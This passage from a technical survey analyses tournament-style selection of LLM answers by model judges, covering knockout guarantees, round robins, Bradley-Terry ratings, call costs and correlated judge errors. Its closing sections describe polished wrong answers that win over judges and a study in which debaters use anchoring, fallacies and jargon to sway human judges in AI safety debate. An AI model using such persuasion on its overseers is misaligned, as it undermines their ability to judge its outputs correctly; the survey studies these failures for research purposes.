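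The obvious way to reduce match errors is to repeat the judgement. If each judgement is correct with probability 0.8, taking the majority of five independent judgements raises the accuracy for the match to 0.942. A lone correct candidate then survives four rounds with probability 0.79 instead of 0.41.

### Two guarantees

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that a knockout can make failure as rare as desired, given two assumptions about the problem. The model must have some chance f > 0 of writing a correct solution. The judge must also pick the correct solution with probability at least p > 0.5 in every pairing of a correct solution with a wrong one.

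One theorem increases both the number of candidates, N, and the number of independent judgements per match, K. It gives

chance of failure ≤ (1 − f)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²),

where ⌈log₂ N⌉ is the number of rounds. Failure thus falls exponentially as N and K grow together.

The proof adds up two risks. The first is that no candidate is correct, which has probability at most (1 − f)^N. The second is that at least one is correct, but the majority picks the wrong side in a match on its path to the final. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the chance that an average of independent trials strays far from its expected value, implies that this happens in a given contested match with probability at most e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²). If it never happens, each match on the path passes on a correct solution, though perhaps not the one that started there. Multiplying the bound for one match by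 the number of rounds bounds the chance of an error anywhere on the path.

For f = 0.30 and p = 0.8, halving the permitted failure rate takes about two more candidates and four more judgements per match. The number of judgements grows with 1/(p − 0.5)², so a judge with p = 0.6 must make nine times as many judgements as one with p = 0.8. Older work on knockouts with unreliable comparisons found a similar dependence. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an algorithm by Falahatgar and colleagues that finds an option within a margin ε of the best. The number of comparisons it uses grows in proportion to the number of options and to 1/ε².

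The other theorem keeps K fixed, even at one, and increases only N. The chance of failure then falls as a power of N, which is slower. The proof uses the recursion above. While f is below one half, each round multiplies it by at least 1 + (p − 0.5). Once f is above one half, each round multiplies the remaining chance of failure by at most 1 − (p − 0.5). Each extra round doubles the number of candidates needed, so reducing the chance of failure by a constant factor per round gives a power law in N.

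Both bounds are loose. To guarantee 99% success with f = 0.30 and p = 0.8, the theorem about N alone requires 8,192 candidates, but the recursion shows that 256 are enough. With 16 candidates, the other theorem requires 36 judgements per match, but an exact calculation gives 19.

The guarantee can also hold on problems that a real tournament would usually get wrong. Chen and colleagues describe two models that can each solve a problem the other can't. On its own problem, each model writes a correct solution 20% of the time and judges with p = 0.7. On the other's problem, it never writes a correct solution and judges at random. Mixing the two models gives f = 0.1 and p = 0.6 on both problems, which satisfies the assumptions. But with one judgement per match, the recursion gives only a 43% chance of success with 1,024 candidates.

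If the independence assumptions hold, extra judgements can be a better use of compute than extra candidates. With f = 0.30 and p = 0.8, a bracket of 16 candidates with five judgements per match takes 16 + 75 = 91 model calls and succeeds 97.7% of the time. A bracket of 64 with one judgement per match takes 127 calls and succeeds 96.5%.

### Tests with up to 64 candidates

Chen and colleagues tested the knockout on GPQA (over 1,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions), MMLU-Pro (1,400 questions from it, covering 14 subjects) and MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems). They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and an equal mixture of the two. Each match had four judgements and no debaters.

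On GPQA, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. Chen and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, only on a harder subset of GPQA, where its accuracy rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. They report that the knockout also worked on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, though its benefit varied by subject. All the models improved with more candidates on engineering questions, but on philosophy questions Llama improved more than the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare two chains of engineering reasoning step by step, but can't judge answers to a knowledge question well if it lacks the facts.

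For every model except Llama, the knockout was more accurate than a majority vote over the same number of candidates. That comparison favours the knockout, which uses extra calls for judging. But the mixture did better with a knockout of eight candidates, which takes 36 calls, than with a majority vote over 64. These differences come from a single run of each model on each dataset, without error bars.

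To check the theory, Chen and colleagues estimated f and p for each GPQA question from the tournament records, giving more weight to later rounds, where the surviving candidates tend to be stronger. They then ran new tournaments on the questions where the estimated p was above 0.5 and the original pool contained both correct and wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as N grew, then levelled off, probably because some estimates of p were too high. It came closer to 100% when they kept only questions with an estimated p above 0.6 or 0.7. These results support the condition p > 0.5, but they don't help a system recognise such questions in advance, because estimating p requires the answer key.

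### Repeated judgements share their errors

In practice, extra judgements help much less than the independence formula predicts. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to compare two answers and used it to run knockouts among 32 candidates. A single judgement was right on 80.7% of pairs. If five such judgements had been independent, their majority would have been right on 94.7% of pairs, but it was right on 81.7%. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 77.4% to 79.7%.

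A judge with an average accuracy of 80% could be right 80% of the time on every pair, with random errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts would then raise its accuracy to 94%. Or it could always be right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, in which case asking it again changes nothing. The results suggest that model judges are closer to the second case. Chen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy barely changed with K once each model had judged the pair in both orders. They attribute this mainly to a low randomness setting, which makes a model likely to repeat its verdict.

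Different models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of them helps less than a panel of independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Kohli calculates from the correlations between the models' errors that the nine judges provide as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

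Asking different questions about the same pair may work better than repeating one question. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, making five identical requests per match to choose the better solution raised a knockout's accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points over making one, on the four tasks with right answers. Replacing those five requests with five different ones, about, for example, calculation errors, logical soundness or edge cases, raised accuracy by a further 2 to 13 points with the same number of judgements.

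### Why average match accuracy misleads

Match accuracy also differs between problems. Suppose f = 0.30 on every problem, but p is 0.9 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half. Average match accuracy is then 0.65. The table compares the chance of a correct answer on this mixture with the chance if p were 0.65 on every problem.

| Candidates | Problems with p = 0.9 | Problems with p = 0.4 | Overall | If p were 0.65 on every problem |
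|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The average predicts the result well for up to eight candidates. Beyond that, accuracy on the easy half can rise only a little further, while accuracy on the hard half keeps falling. Overall accuracy peaks at 0.56 with about 32 candidates and then falls slowly towards 0.50, so an experiment that ends at 64 candidates, such as Chen and colleagues', could easily miss the decline.

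Repeated judging doesn't solve this, because it makes a judge that is usually wrong more consistently wrong. Five independent judgements per match would raise p from 0.9 to 0.99 on the easy half but lower it from 0.4 to 0.32 on the hard half. With 16 candidates, overall accuracy would fall from 0.55 to 0.53.

A similar gap appears in real data. One task in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* gives the model a chess game with the last move incomplete and asks for a legal square to finish it. A single answer from GPT-5.2 was right 57.3% of the time, and the judges picked the correct answer in 87.9% of contested matches. With those two averages, the recursion predicts 97% accuracy for eight candidates, but the knockout scored 70.0%.

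Much of the gap arises because 20% of the problems had no correct candidate among the eight, which the average of 57.3% doesn't show. But on the other 80%, the knockout still succeeded only 87.5% of the time, where the recursion predicts about 99%. Average match accuracy may be too high an estimate here because problems with many correct candidates count for more. With eight candidates, a problem with four correct ones has 16 possible contested pairs, while a problem with one has only seven. Doubling the pool to 16 raised accuracy to only 72.3%, and on 8.7% of problems a correct candidate was present but lost.

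### What debate would have to change

How much a knockout gains when debate raises p depends on where p starts and how many candidates there are. For f = 0.30, the recursion gives these chances of a correct answer:

| Match accuracy | 16 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

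With 16 candidates, success rises fairly smoothly with p, most steeply between 0.5 and 0.7. With 1,024 candidates, p = 0.5 is close to a dividing line between failure and success. Once p rises above 0.5, adding candidates also helps rather than hurts.

With 16 candidates, a debate that made the judge perfect on the easy half of the mixture above would raise overall accuracy only from 0.55 to 0.58. A debate that instead raised p from 0.4 to 0.6 on the hard half would raise overall accuracy to 0.72. The hard half might consist of problems like the one about k, if the judge tends to make the same mistake as most candidates.

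Rough estimates based on Elasky and colleagues' error rates suggest that a critic's opening statement raised match accuracy from 64% to 83% for their larger Qwen models on code. If those rates applied to every problem and f were 0.30, success with 16 candidates would rise from 0.56 to 0.88. But the rates are averages, and the published figures don't show whether the critic helped on problems the judge usually got wrong or only on those it usually got right. For the gpt-oss models, estimated match accuracy fell slightly with the critic, which would lower a knockout's success rate.

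Debate also has to do better than other uses of the same number of calls. A six-call debate uses as many calls as three plain comparisons, each run in both orders. Those repeats would be a strong alternative to debate if the judgements were independent, but the measured gains from repeating the same question are only a few points. Asking the judge several different questions about the two candidates is a stronger alternative, and it needs no debaters.

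## Round robins, Swiss pairing and ratings

In a knockout, a single wrong verdict can eliminate the only correct candidate. Other formats let a candidate lose a match and still win the tournament, but they need more matches.

### Full and partial round robins

In a full round robin, every candidate meets every other candidate once. That takes N(N − 1)/2 matches, which is 120 for 16 candidates and 2,016 for 64. Under Copeland's rule, the system returns the candidate with the most wins.

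Suppose only one of 16 candidates is correct, it wins each match with probability 0.8, and the judge chooses between wrong candidates at random. In a round robin, the correct candidate wins 12 of its 15 matches on average and a wrong one wins about seven, so the correct candidate comes first about three-quarters of the time. It would win a knockout only 41% of the time.

A knockout could also use 105 judgements, by taking the majority of seven in each of its 15 matches. If those judgements were independent, the correct candidate would win 87% of the time. The round robin has an advantage when repeated judgements of the same pair share errors, as they usually do, because it uses the extra judgements on new pairs.

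Copeland's rule also rewards wins over wrong candidates, a weakness that a knockout lacks. Suppose one wrong candidate is so polished that it always beats the other 14 wrong ones. The correct candidate still wins each of its matches with probability 0.8, but it comes first only about 10% of the time because it has to win nearly all of them. In a knockout its chance would still be 41%, since it doesn't matter which wrong candidates it meets.

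The round robin beat the knockout in the one direct test. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* played all 28 matches among eight candidates on the chess task described earlier. The candidate with the most wins was correct on 75.7% of problems, compared with 70.0% for the knockout. Only 80% of the problems had a correct candidate, so the knockout was 10 points below the highest possible score. The round robin recovered 5.7 of those points, using four times as many matches.

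A partial round robin reduces the number of matches to Nk/2 by giving each candidate k randomly chosen opponents. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* uses this method. For each subtask of the 2025 olympiad, gpt-oss-120b wrote 5,000 programs, and the system grouped those that gave identical outputs on 100 test inputs. It then entered the program with the longest reasoning from each group into the tournament. Each entrant played 10 opponents, and the system ranked the groups by wins. Playing more than 10 matches per group added little improvement.

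The system scored 446.75 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal. Submitting programs at random scored 300.10, and starting with the largest groups scored 299.87, so group size did not help identify correct programs on problems this hard. Part of the gain came from the rule for choosing entrants, because the score fell to 406.49 when the system entered a random program from each group. The result is better evidence about ranking than about picking one answer, because the contest allows 50 submissions per problem and the system could keep submitting until it solved a subtask.

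### Swiss pairing

A Swiss tournament eliminates no candidates. The first round pairs them at random, each later round pairs candidates with the same or similar records, and the candidate with the best record at the end wins. A tournament with N candidates usually has log₂ N rounds, rounded up, with N/2 matches in each. For 16 candidates that is 32 matches, and for 64 it is 192.

With that number of rounds, a Swiss tournament chooses no better than a knockout. If N is a power of two and every match pairs candidates with equal records, half the unbeaten candidates lose in each round until only the winner is left. Matches between candidates that have already lost can't change the winner. With 16 candidates, a Swiss tournament plays 17 more matches than a knockout, but these only help to rank the rest of the pool.

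On the chess task, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* reports 70.3% for Swiss pairing and 70.0% for the knockout. Double elimination, in which a candidate leaves after its second loss, reached 72.3%. Redrawing the knockout bracket at random five times gave scores between 68.7% and 71.3%, so even double elimination's lead is small. When the task was to find the best chess move, double elimination beat the knockout with one model and lost to it with the other.

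Swiss pairing can improve the choice if the tournament runs longer or records more than wins and losses. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) does both. In each match, the model rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and the higher rating wins. The match's weight is the gap between the ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. For example, a candidate that wins one match 9–3 and loses another 5–6 has weights of 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86, instead of 0.5.

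The system first matches every candidate with at least two opponents. It then repeatedly sorts the candidates by score and pairs those with nearly equal scores, until it has used its budget of 16 to 48 comparisons for 16 candidates. It pairs near-equals because their results are the hardest to predict and so add the most information. With gpt-oss-20B on 131 programming problems, this rule selected a correct program 76.3% of the time, against 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of only five problems.

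Judges are also least reliable on close pairs. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a judging model called JEV on 27,367 pairs of statements, each in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 0.95. Judging each pair in both orders therefore matters more in a system that seeks out close pairs.

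### Ratings fitted to the results

When candidates have faced different opponents, their win counts aren't directly comparable. The Bradley-Terry model handles this by giving each candidate i a strength sᵢ and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The system then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose A wins three of four judgements against B, and B wins three of four against C. The fitted strengths put A above B by ln 3, about 1.1, and B above C by the same amount. The model therefore predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the two were never compared directly.

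If two candidates have the same number of matches and wins, Bradley-Terry gives the higher strength to the one with harder opponents. In a full round robin, every candidate plays all the others, so Bradley-Terry produces the same order as counting wins. A candidate that wins every match would get an infinite strength without a small penalty on large values.

*OpenDeepThink* uses this model with 20 candidates. Each candidate meets four random opponents, a tie counts as half a win for each side, and the system fits the candidates' strengths. It then drops the bottom quarter and has the language model rewrite the rest, using the criticisms the judge wrote during the matches. The top quarter also survive in their original form. After three generations, each candidate plays 10 opponents in a final round. The process takes 285 calls, of which 220 are comparisons.

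Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale, on which one unit of Bradley-Terry strength equals about 174 points. The usual way to compute them is to update both ratings after each match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the constant K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose a solution that gives 240, rated 1,200, meets a solution that gives 552, rated 1,300. The first solution's expected result is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)) = 0.36. If it wins and K is 32, it gains 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points and its opponent loses 20.5, so the ratings become 1,220.5 and 1,279.5. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only 11.5 points and its opponent would have lost 11.5.

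Elo ratings depend on match order, because beating an opponent early, before its rating has risen, earns fewer points than beating it later. Elo suits a system that keeps adding candidates, such as Google's Co-Scientist. For a fixed pool, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once avoids the problem.

### What debate adds to the bill

The table counts the model calls each format needs, using the earlier rates of two calls for a plain match and six for a debated match with two turns per debater. It excludes the calls used to write the candidate answers.

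| Format | Matches, 16 candidates | Plain calls | Debated calls | Matches, 64 candidates | Plain calls | Debated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 15 | 30 | 90 | 63 | 126 | 378 |
| Double elimination (at most) | 31 | 62 | 186 | 127 | 254 | 762 |
| Swiss, log₂ N rounds | 32 | 64 | 192 | 192 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Partial round robin, 10 opponents each | 80 | 160 | 480 | 320 | 640 | 1,920 |
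| Full round robin | 120 | 240 | 720 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 12,096 |

Debate triples the number of calls in every format. A debated knockout among 16 candidates needs 90 calls. With the same number of calls, a system could instead run 45 matches without debate, giving each candidate five or six opponents.

A tournament can use many tokens even without debate. The olympiad system's tournament used 7.3 billion tokens, as many as writing all the programs, with only one judge call per match. If each match also had four debater turns, and each turn used as many tokens as a judgement, the tournament would use about 36 billion.

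Writing the arguments once per candidate, rather than for every match, would cut a full round robin from 720 calls to 256. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of their debates came from the critic's opening statement, which discusses a single solution. A system could write 16 such statements and show the judge the relevant two in each match. But a critic working on one candidate can't respond to the particular opponent.

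Formats also differ in how long they take. All the matches in a full or partial round robin can run at once, so a round robin with debate needs only three calls in sequence, two for the debate turns and one for the verdict. A knockout with debate among 16 candidates needs 12, because each of its four rounds has to wait for the previous one.

### Plain comparison against grading alone

Comparing candidates without debate works better than grading each one separately, so debate has to improve on comparison. When Singh and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B choose among 16 of its own programs on CodeContests, it picked a correct one 66.1% of the time by grading and 73.3% by comparing. For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the figures were 39.4% and 46.1%.

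Comparison used more calls in those tests, but the advantage held when both methods had the same budget. With 64 calls for writing and judging together, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with grading and 45% with comparison on programming problems. One reason is the ties for top marks mentioned earlier. On one problem, the grader gave 12 of 16 programs full marks and chose one that was too slow on large inputs. The difference in speed between the two algorithms was easier for the model to detect when it compared them side by side.

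The most quoted figures for this advantage, 86% for pairwise comparison against 59% for grading, come from *OpenDeepThink*. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 500 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong program for the same problem. The two figures aren't comparable, because grading counted as right only if the judge passed the correct program and failed the wrong one. A judge guessing at random would get a quarter of the pairs right by grading and half by comparison.

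The formula given earlier for a judge that passes or fails each candidate allows a fairer comparison. The judge passed 96.4% of the correct programs and 37.8% of the wrong ones. If the system broke ties at random, match accuracy would be ½ + ½(0.964 − 0.378) = 79%. Comparing candidates therefore improves match accuracy by about 7 points, which is still worth having.

Much of the system's success on the 64 hardest problems came from improving the drafts rather than choosing among them. A random first draft was correct 11% of the time. Bradley-Terry selection from the first 20 drafts raised this to 23%, using 40 comparisons, while judging each draft separately as pass or fail 14 times reached 26% but took seven times as many judging calls. Accuracy rose to 50% after three generations of rewriting. The paper attributes 25 points of the 39-point gain over a random first draft to better candidates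 and 14 to selection. A rival system that rewrote its drafts six times and then graded them separately reached 41% at a similar cost.

A tournament can work even when one model fills every role, the arrangement in which debate has the weakest record. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, GPT-5-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 150 competition problems, and its most common answer was correct on 53.3% of them. A knockout in which GPT-5-mini also judged every match, by voting on five aspects of the solutions, reached 64.7%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the writer and a smaller Gemini model as the judge, the most common answer was already correct 96.7% of the time, and the knockout added only 1.3 points.

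Another way to use compute is to train the judge. Singh and colleagues jointly trained a model with four billion parameters to write solutions and compare them. On one set of programming problems, the solutions it selected were correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to write solutions and grade each one separately.

### Where plain comparison goes wrong

A judge comparing answers side by side can still choose the wrong one. Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight patches for each of 300 software bugs, seeing only the bug report and the patches. Its chosen patches resolved 33.3% of the bugs when it compared them and 28.3% when it graded them. But in one comparison it passed over a correct fix of a few lines for a patch that looked more thorough but changed two files and broke something else. A debater could have told the judge what the larger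 patch broke, though the other debater would probably have argued that it was more thorough.

Comparison may also be less reliable where correctness is a matter of judgement. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, *OpenDeepThink* chose the right answer 58.5% of the time before any rewriting and 54.3% after two generations. Accuracy rose from 56% to 61% in mathematics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences, and from 70% to 40% in a mixed category. Those two falls amount to only two of eight questions and three of ten, respectively.

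A majority vote over the same answers became 3.1 points more accurate while the tournament's choice got worse. This suggests that selection, not rewriting alone, caused at least part of the overall decline.

### Cycles

A judge's verdicts form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No ranking can agree with all three results. A judge that tossed a coin for each match would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

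Several studies have measured how often model judges do this. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' replies to the same instructions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions. The table also includes JEV and the single-aspect judges from the knockout study.

| Judge | Material | Triples with inconsistent verdicts | Source |
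|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 80 responses | 0.8% | *JEV versus LLMs* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Solutions to problems | 2.5–6.8% | *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* |
| GPT-5-mini | Solutions to problems | 4.3–10.8% | *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
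| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot replies | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot replies | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

These rates are only roughly comparable, because their definitions may differ. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a triple as inconsistent if A beats B and B beats C, but the judge calls A and C a tie.

Cycles are more common with weaker judges, as *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also notes in its review of earlier work. GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than random choice. Close contests also produce more cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was 4.0% when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were similar. Candidates sampled from one model are often similar, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for a tournament.

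A low rate of cycles doesn't mean that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. If errors were independent and match accuracy were 0.8, a triple with one correct and two wrong candidates would form a cycle 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. The judges that compared solutions had lower rates, as we would expect if their mistakes follow a consistent but partly wrong ranking.

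Many cycles are also harmless. If all three candidates are wrong, or all three are correct, it makes no difference which one advances. A cycle that contains both kinds can form only if the judge picked a wrong candidate over a correct one in at least one match.

Cycles affect the formats differently. In a knockout among three candidates that form a cycle, the one that sits out the first match always wins. If A and B play first, A wins and then loses to C. The draw affects larger brackets in the same way, and the cycle goes undetected because the knockout omits the match that would reveal it. A standard Swiss tournament has the same problem, since it picks its winner as a knockout would.

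A full round robin reveals the cycle. Each of the three candidates gets one win from it, so their results against the rest of the pool decide which ranks highest. If they are still level, the system needs a tie-break. Bradley-Terry treats the cycle as noise and, if the three candidates have no other results, gives them equal strengths. When the judge states probabilities, the fit can use those instead of wins, so a narrow verdict counts for less than a clear one. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates how reliable each one is on each comparison.

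Xu and colleagues found that a round robin with Bradley-Terry ratings matched human rankings of 20 chatbots more closely than comparing every chatbot with one fixed opponent, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. They averaged the judge's verdicts on each pair of chatbots over many instructions, and with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the averages contained no cycles. A tournament among candidate answers to a single problem can't remove cycles this way, because it has only one problem to average over.

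### Debated and plain matches at equal compute

None of the studies discussed so far compares debated matches with plain ones in the same tournament at equal compute. The evidence that tournaments select well therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence that a critic can help a judge.

A direct test would keep the candidates, the bracket and the judge fixed. With 16 candidates there are 15 matches, so a budget of 90 calls allows six per match. One version would use them for a debate, and the other would ask the judge three different questions, each with the answers in both orders. The second version is a strong baseline because asking different questions worked better than repeating one in the knockout study.

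The test would also need more than 300 problems, the most that any of these systems used on one benchmark. If debate changed the outcome on 15% of problems, 10% for the better and 5% for the worse, the test would need about 470 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

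## What happens when many candidates compete to convince the judge

A tournament returns the candidate that best convinces the judge, and that candidate may be wrong. The larger the pool, the more likely it is to contain a mistake that the judge finds unusually convincing. The knockout formula is based on a judge who is equally accurate against every wrong candidate, so it doesn't account for this effect.

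### A rare mistake that usually wins

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are correct and 69% contain ordinary mistakes. Correct solutions beat those with ordinary mistakes 80% of the time. The other 1% are wrong but so polished that they beat either of the other kinds 70% of the time. In first-round matches between a correct and a wrong solution, the judge picks the correct one 79.3% of the time instead of 80%, so measuring average match accuracy would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

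A polished mistake has to win four matches to win a knockout with 16 candidates, which has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. With 1,024 candidates it has to win ten, and the probability falls to 0.03. But the larger pool contains about ten such mistakes. Each doubling of the pool doubles the expected number of polished mistakes and multiplies each one's chance of winning by 0.7, so the chance that one of them wins grows by a factor of about 1.4. More exactly, if a share d of the candidates in one round are polished mistakes, their share in the next round is 1.4d − 0.4d².

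| Candidates | Pool contains a polished mistake | A polished mistake wins | A correct candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 56% |
| 16 | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| 64 | 47% | 7% | 89% |
| 256 | 92% | 13% | 86% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| 16,384 | 100% | 59% | 41% |

Accuracy peaks with about 64 candidates and then falls, even though the judge is usually right on this problem. By the final of a 1,024-candidate knockout, nearly all surviving wrong candidates are polished, so the judge is right in only 31% of contested finals. Chen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires the judge to be right more than half the time in every pairing.

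The same thing can happen when a judge grades candidates separately. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the grades of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of samples and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

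n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, if correct answers average 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, n* is e^4.5, or about 90.

A judge that only passes or fails answers can't rank a polished mistake above the other answers it passes, so as the model writes more answers, accuracy levels off instead of falling. A formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) implies that the limit is the share of passed answers that are correct. If 30% of answers are correct and the judge passes 90% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, the limit is 0.27/0.41 = 66%.

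Selection also makes the winner look better than it is, even when the judge's errors are purely random. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. If half the variation in 16 candidates' ratings is noise, the top rating overstates that candidate's merit by about 0.9 standard deviations on average. A system therefore shouldn't use the winner's rating to estimate how likely that answer is to be correct.

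*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the selection effect on code. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then judged them without seeing the software tests used to check them. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the system kept the judge's favorite of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points. The chosen programs were hardly better than random ones, with 29% passing the tests compared with 27%. A judge from the same family with nearly five times as many parameters still left a gap of 38 points.

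That experiment included no debates, and Zhou notes that an opponent who points out errors might change the result. But the experiment shows that a judge can become much more confident in its choices while those choices barely improve.

### Why copies make it worse

Copies of one model have the same blind spots in every match. On the problem about k, a judge that overlooks the sign of the second point in the first round will probably overlook it in the final too.

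*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a model's error repeats when it makes rough numerical estimates. On three of four data sets, errors correlated at about 0.9 between two estimates by the same model and at about 0.6 between estimates by two different models. After the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. A model's estimates thus share a fixed bias on each question, which would explain why repeating a judgement helps so little.

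A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If the errors of k judges correlate at ρ on average, the judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, five judges are worth 1.1 votes. At ρ = 0.6, they are worth 1.5. Even with unlimited judges, the number can't exceed 1/ρ. Errors in numerical estimates may correlate more strongly than errors in verdicts, so these values are only a rough guide to matches.

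The strongest models also make many of the same errors when judging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because leading models' errors correlated about as much across companies, on average, as errors did between Gemini models. Errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07.

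*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to agree more if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Errors also correlate when models forecast events instead of choosing from listed options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

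Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

### Judges that favour their own kind of answer

A judge may also prefer answers that resemble its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked their own and other answers to medical questions, and each model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Because the judges were ranking the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

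Not every judge has this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in older Claude models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than they deserved. In *UDA* (2025), estimates of the preference ranged from −38% to +90% depending on the judge.

If one model wrote every candidate, a general preference for that model's writing can't favour one candidate over another, but a preference for familiar text still could. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. If predictability is the cause, a judge would tend to favour the kind of solution the model writes most often, which gives 552 on the problem about k. None of these studies tested that directly. If several models wrote the candidates, the judge may simply favour those its own model wrote.

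### Persuasive techniques and human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win over human judges with techniques unrelated to the truth. The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each gave three speeches, and neither could invent facts.

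For each story, the team generated one plain debate and 16 altered versions, making 68 debates in total. In each altered version, one side's later speeches used one of four techniques: repeatedly returning to a fact from the opening speech (anchoring), committing logical fallacies, using technical jargon, or making a longer argument. The culprit's accuser used the technique in half the altered versions, and the opponent used it in the other half.

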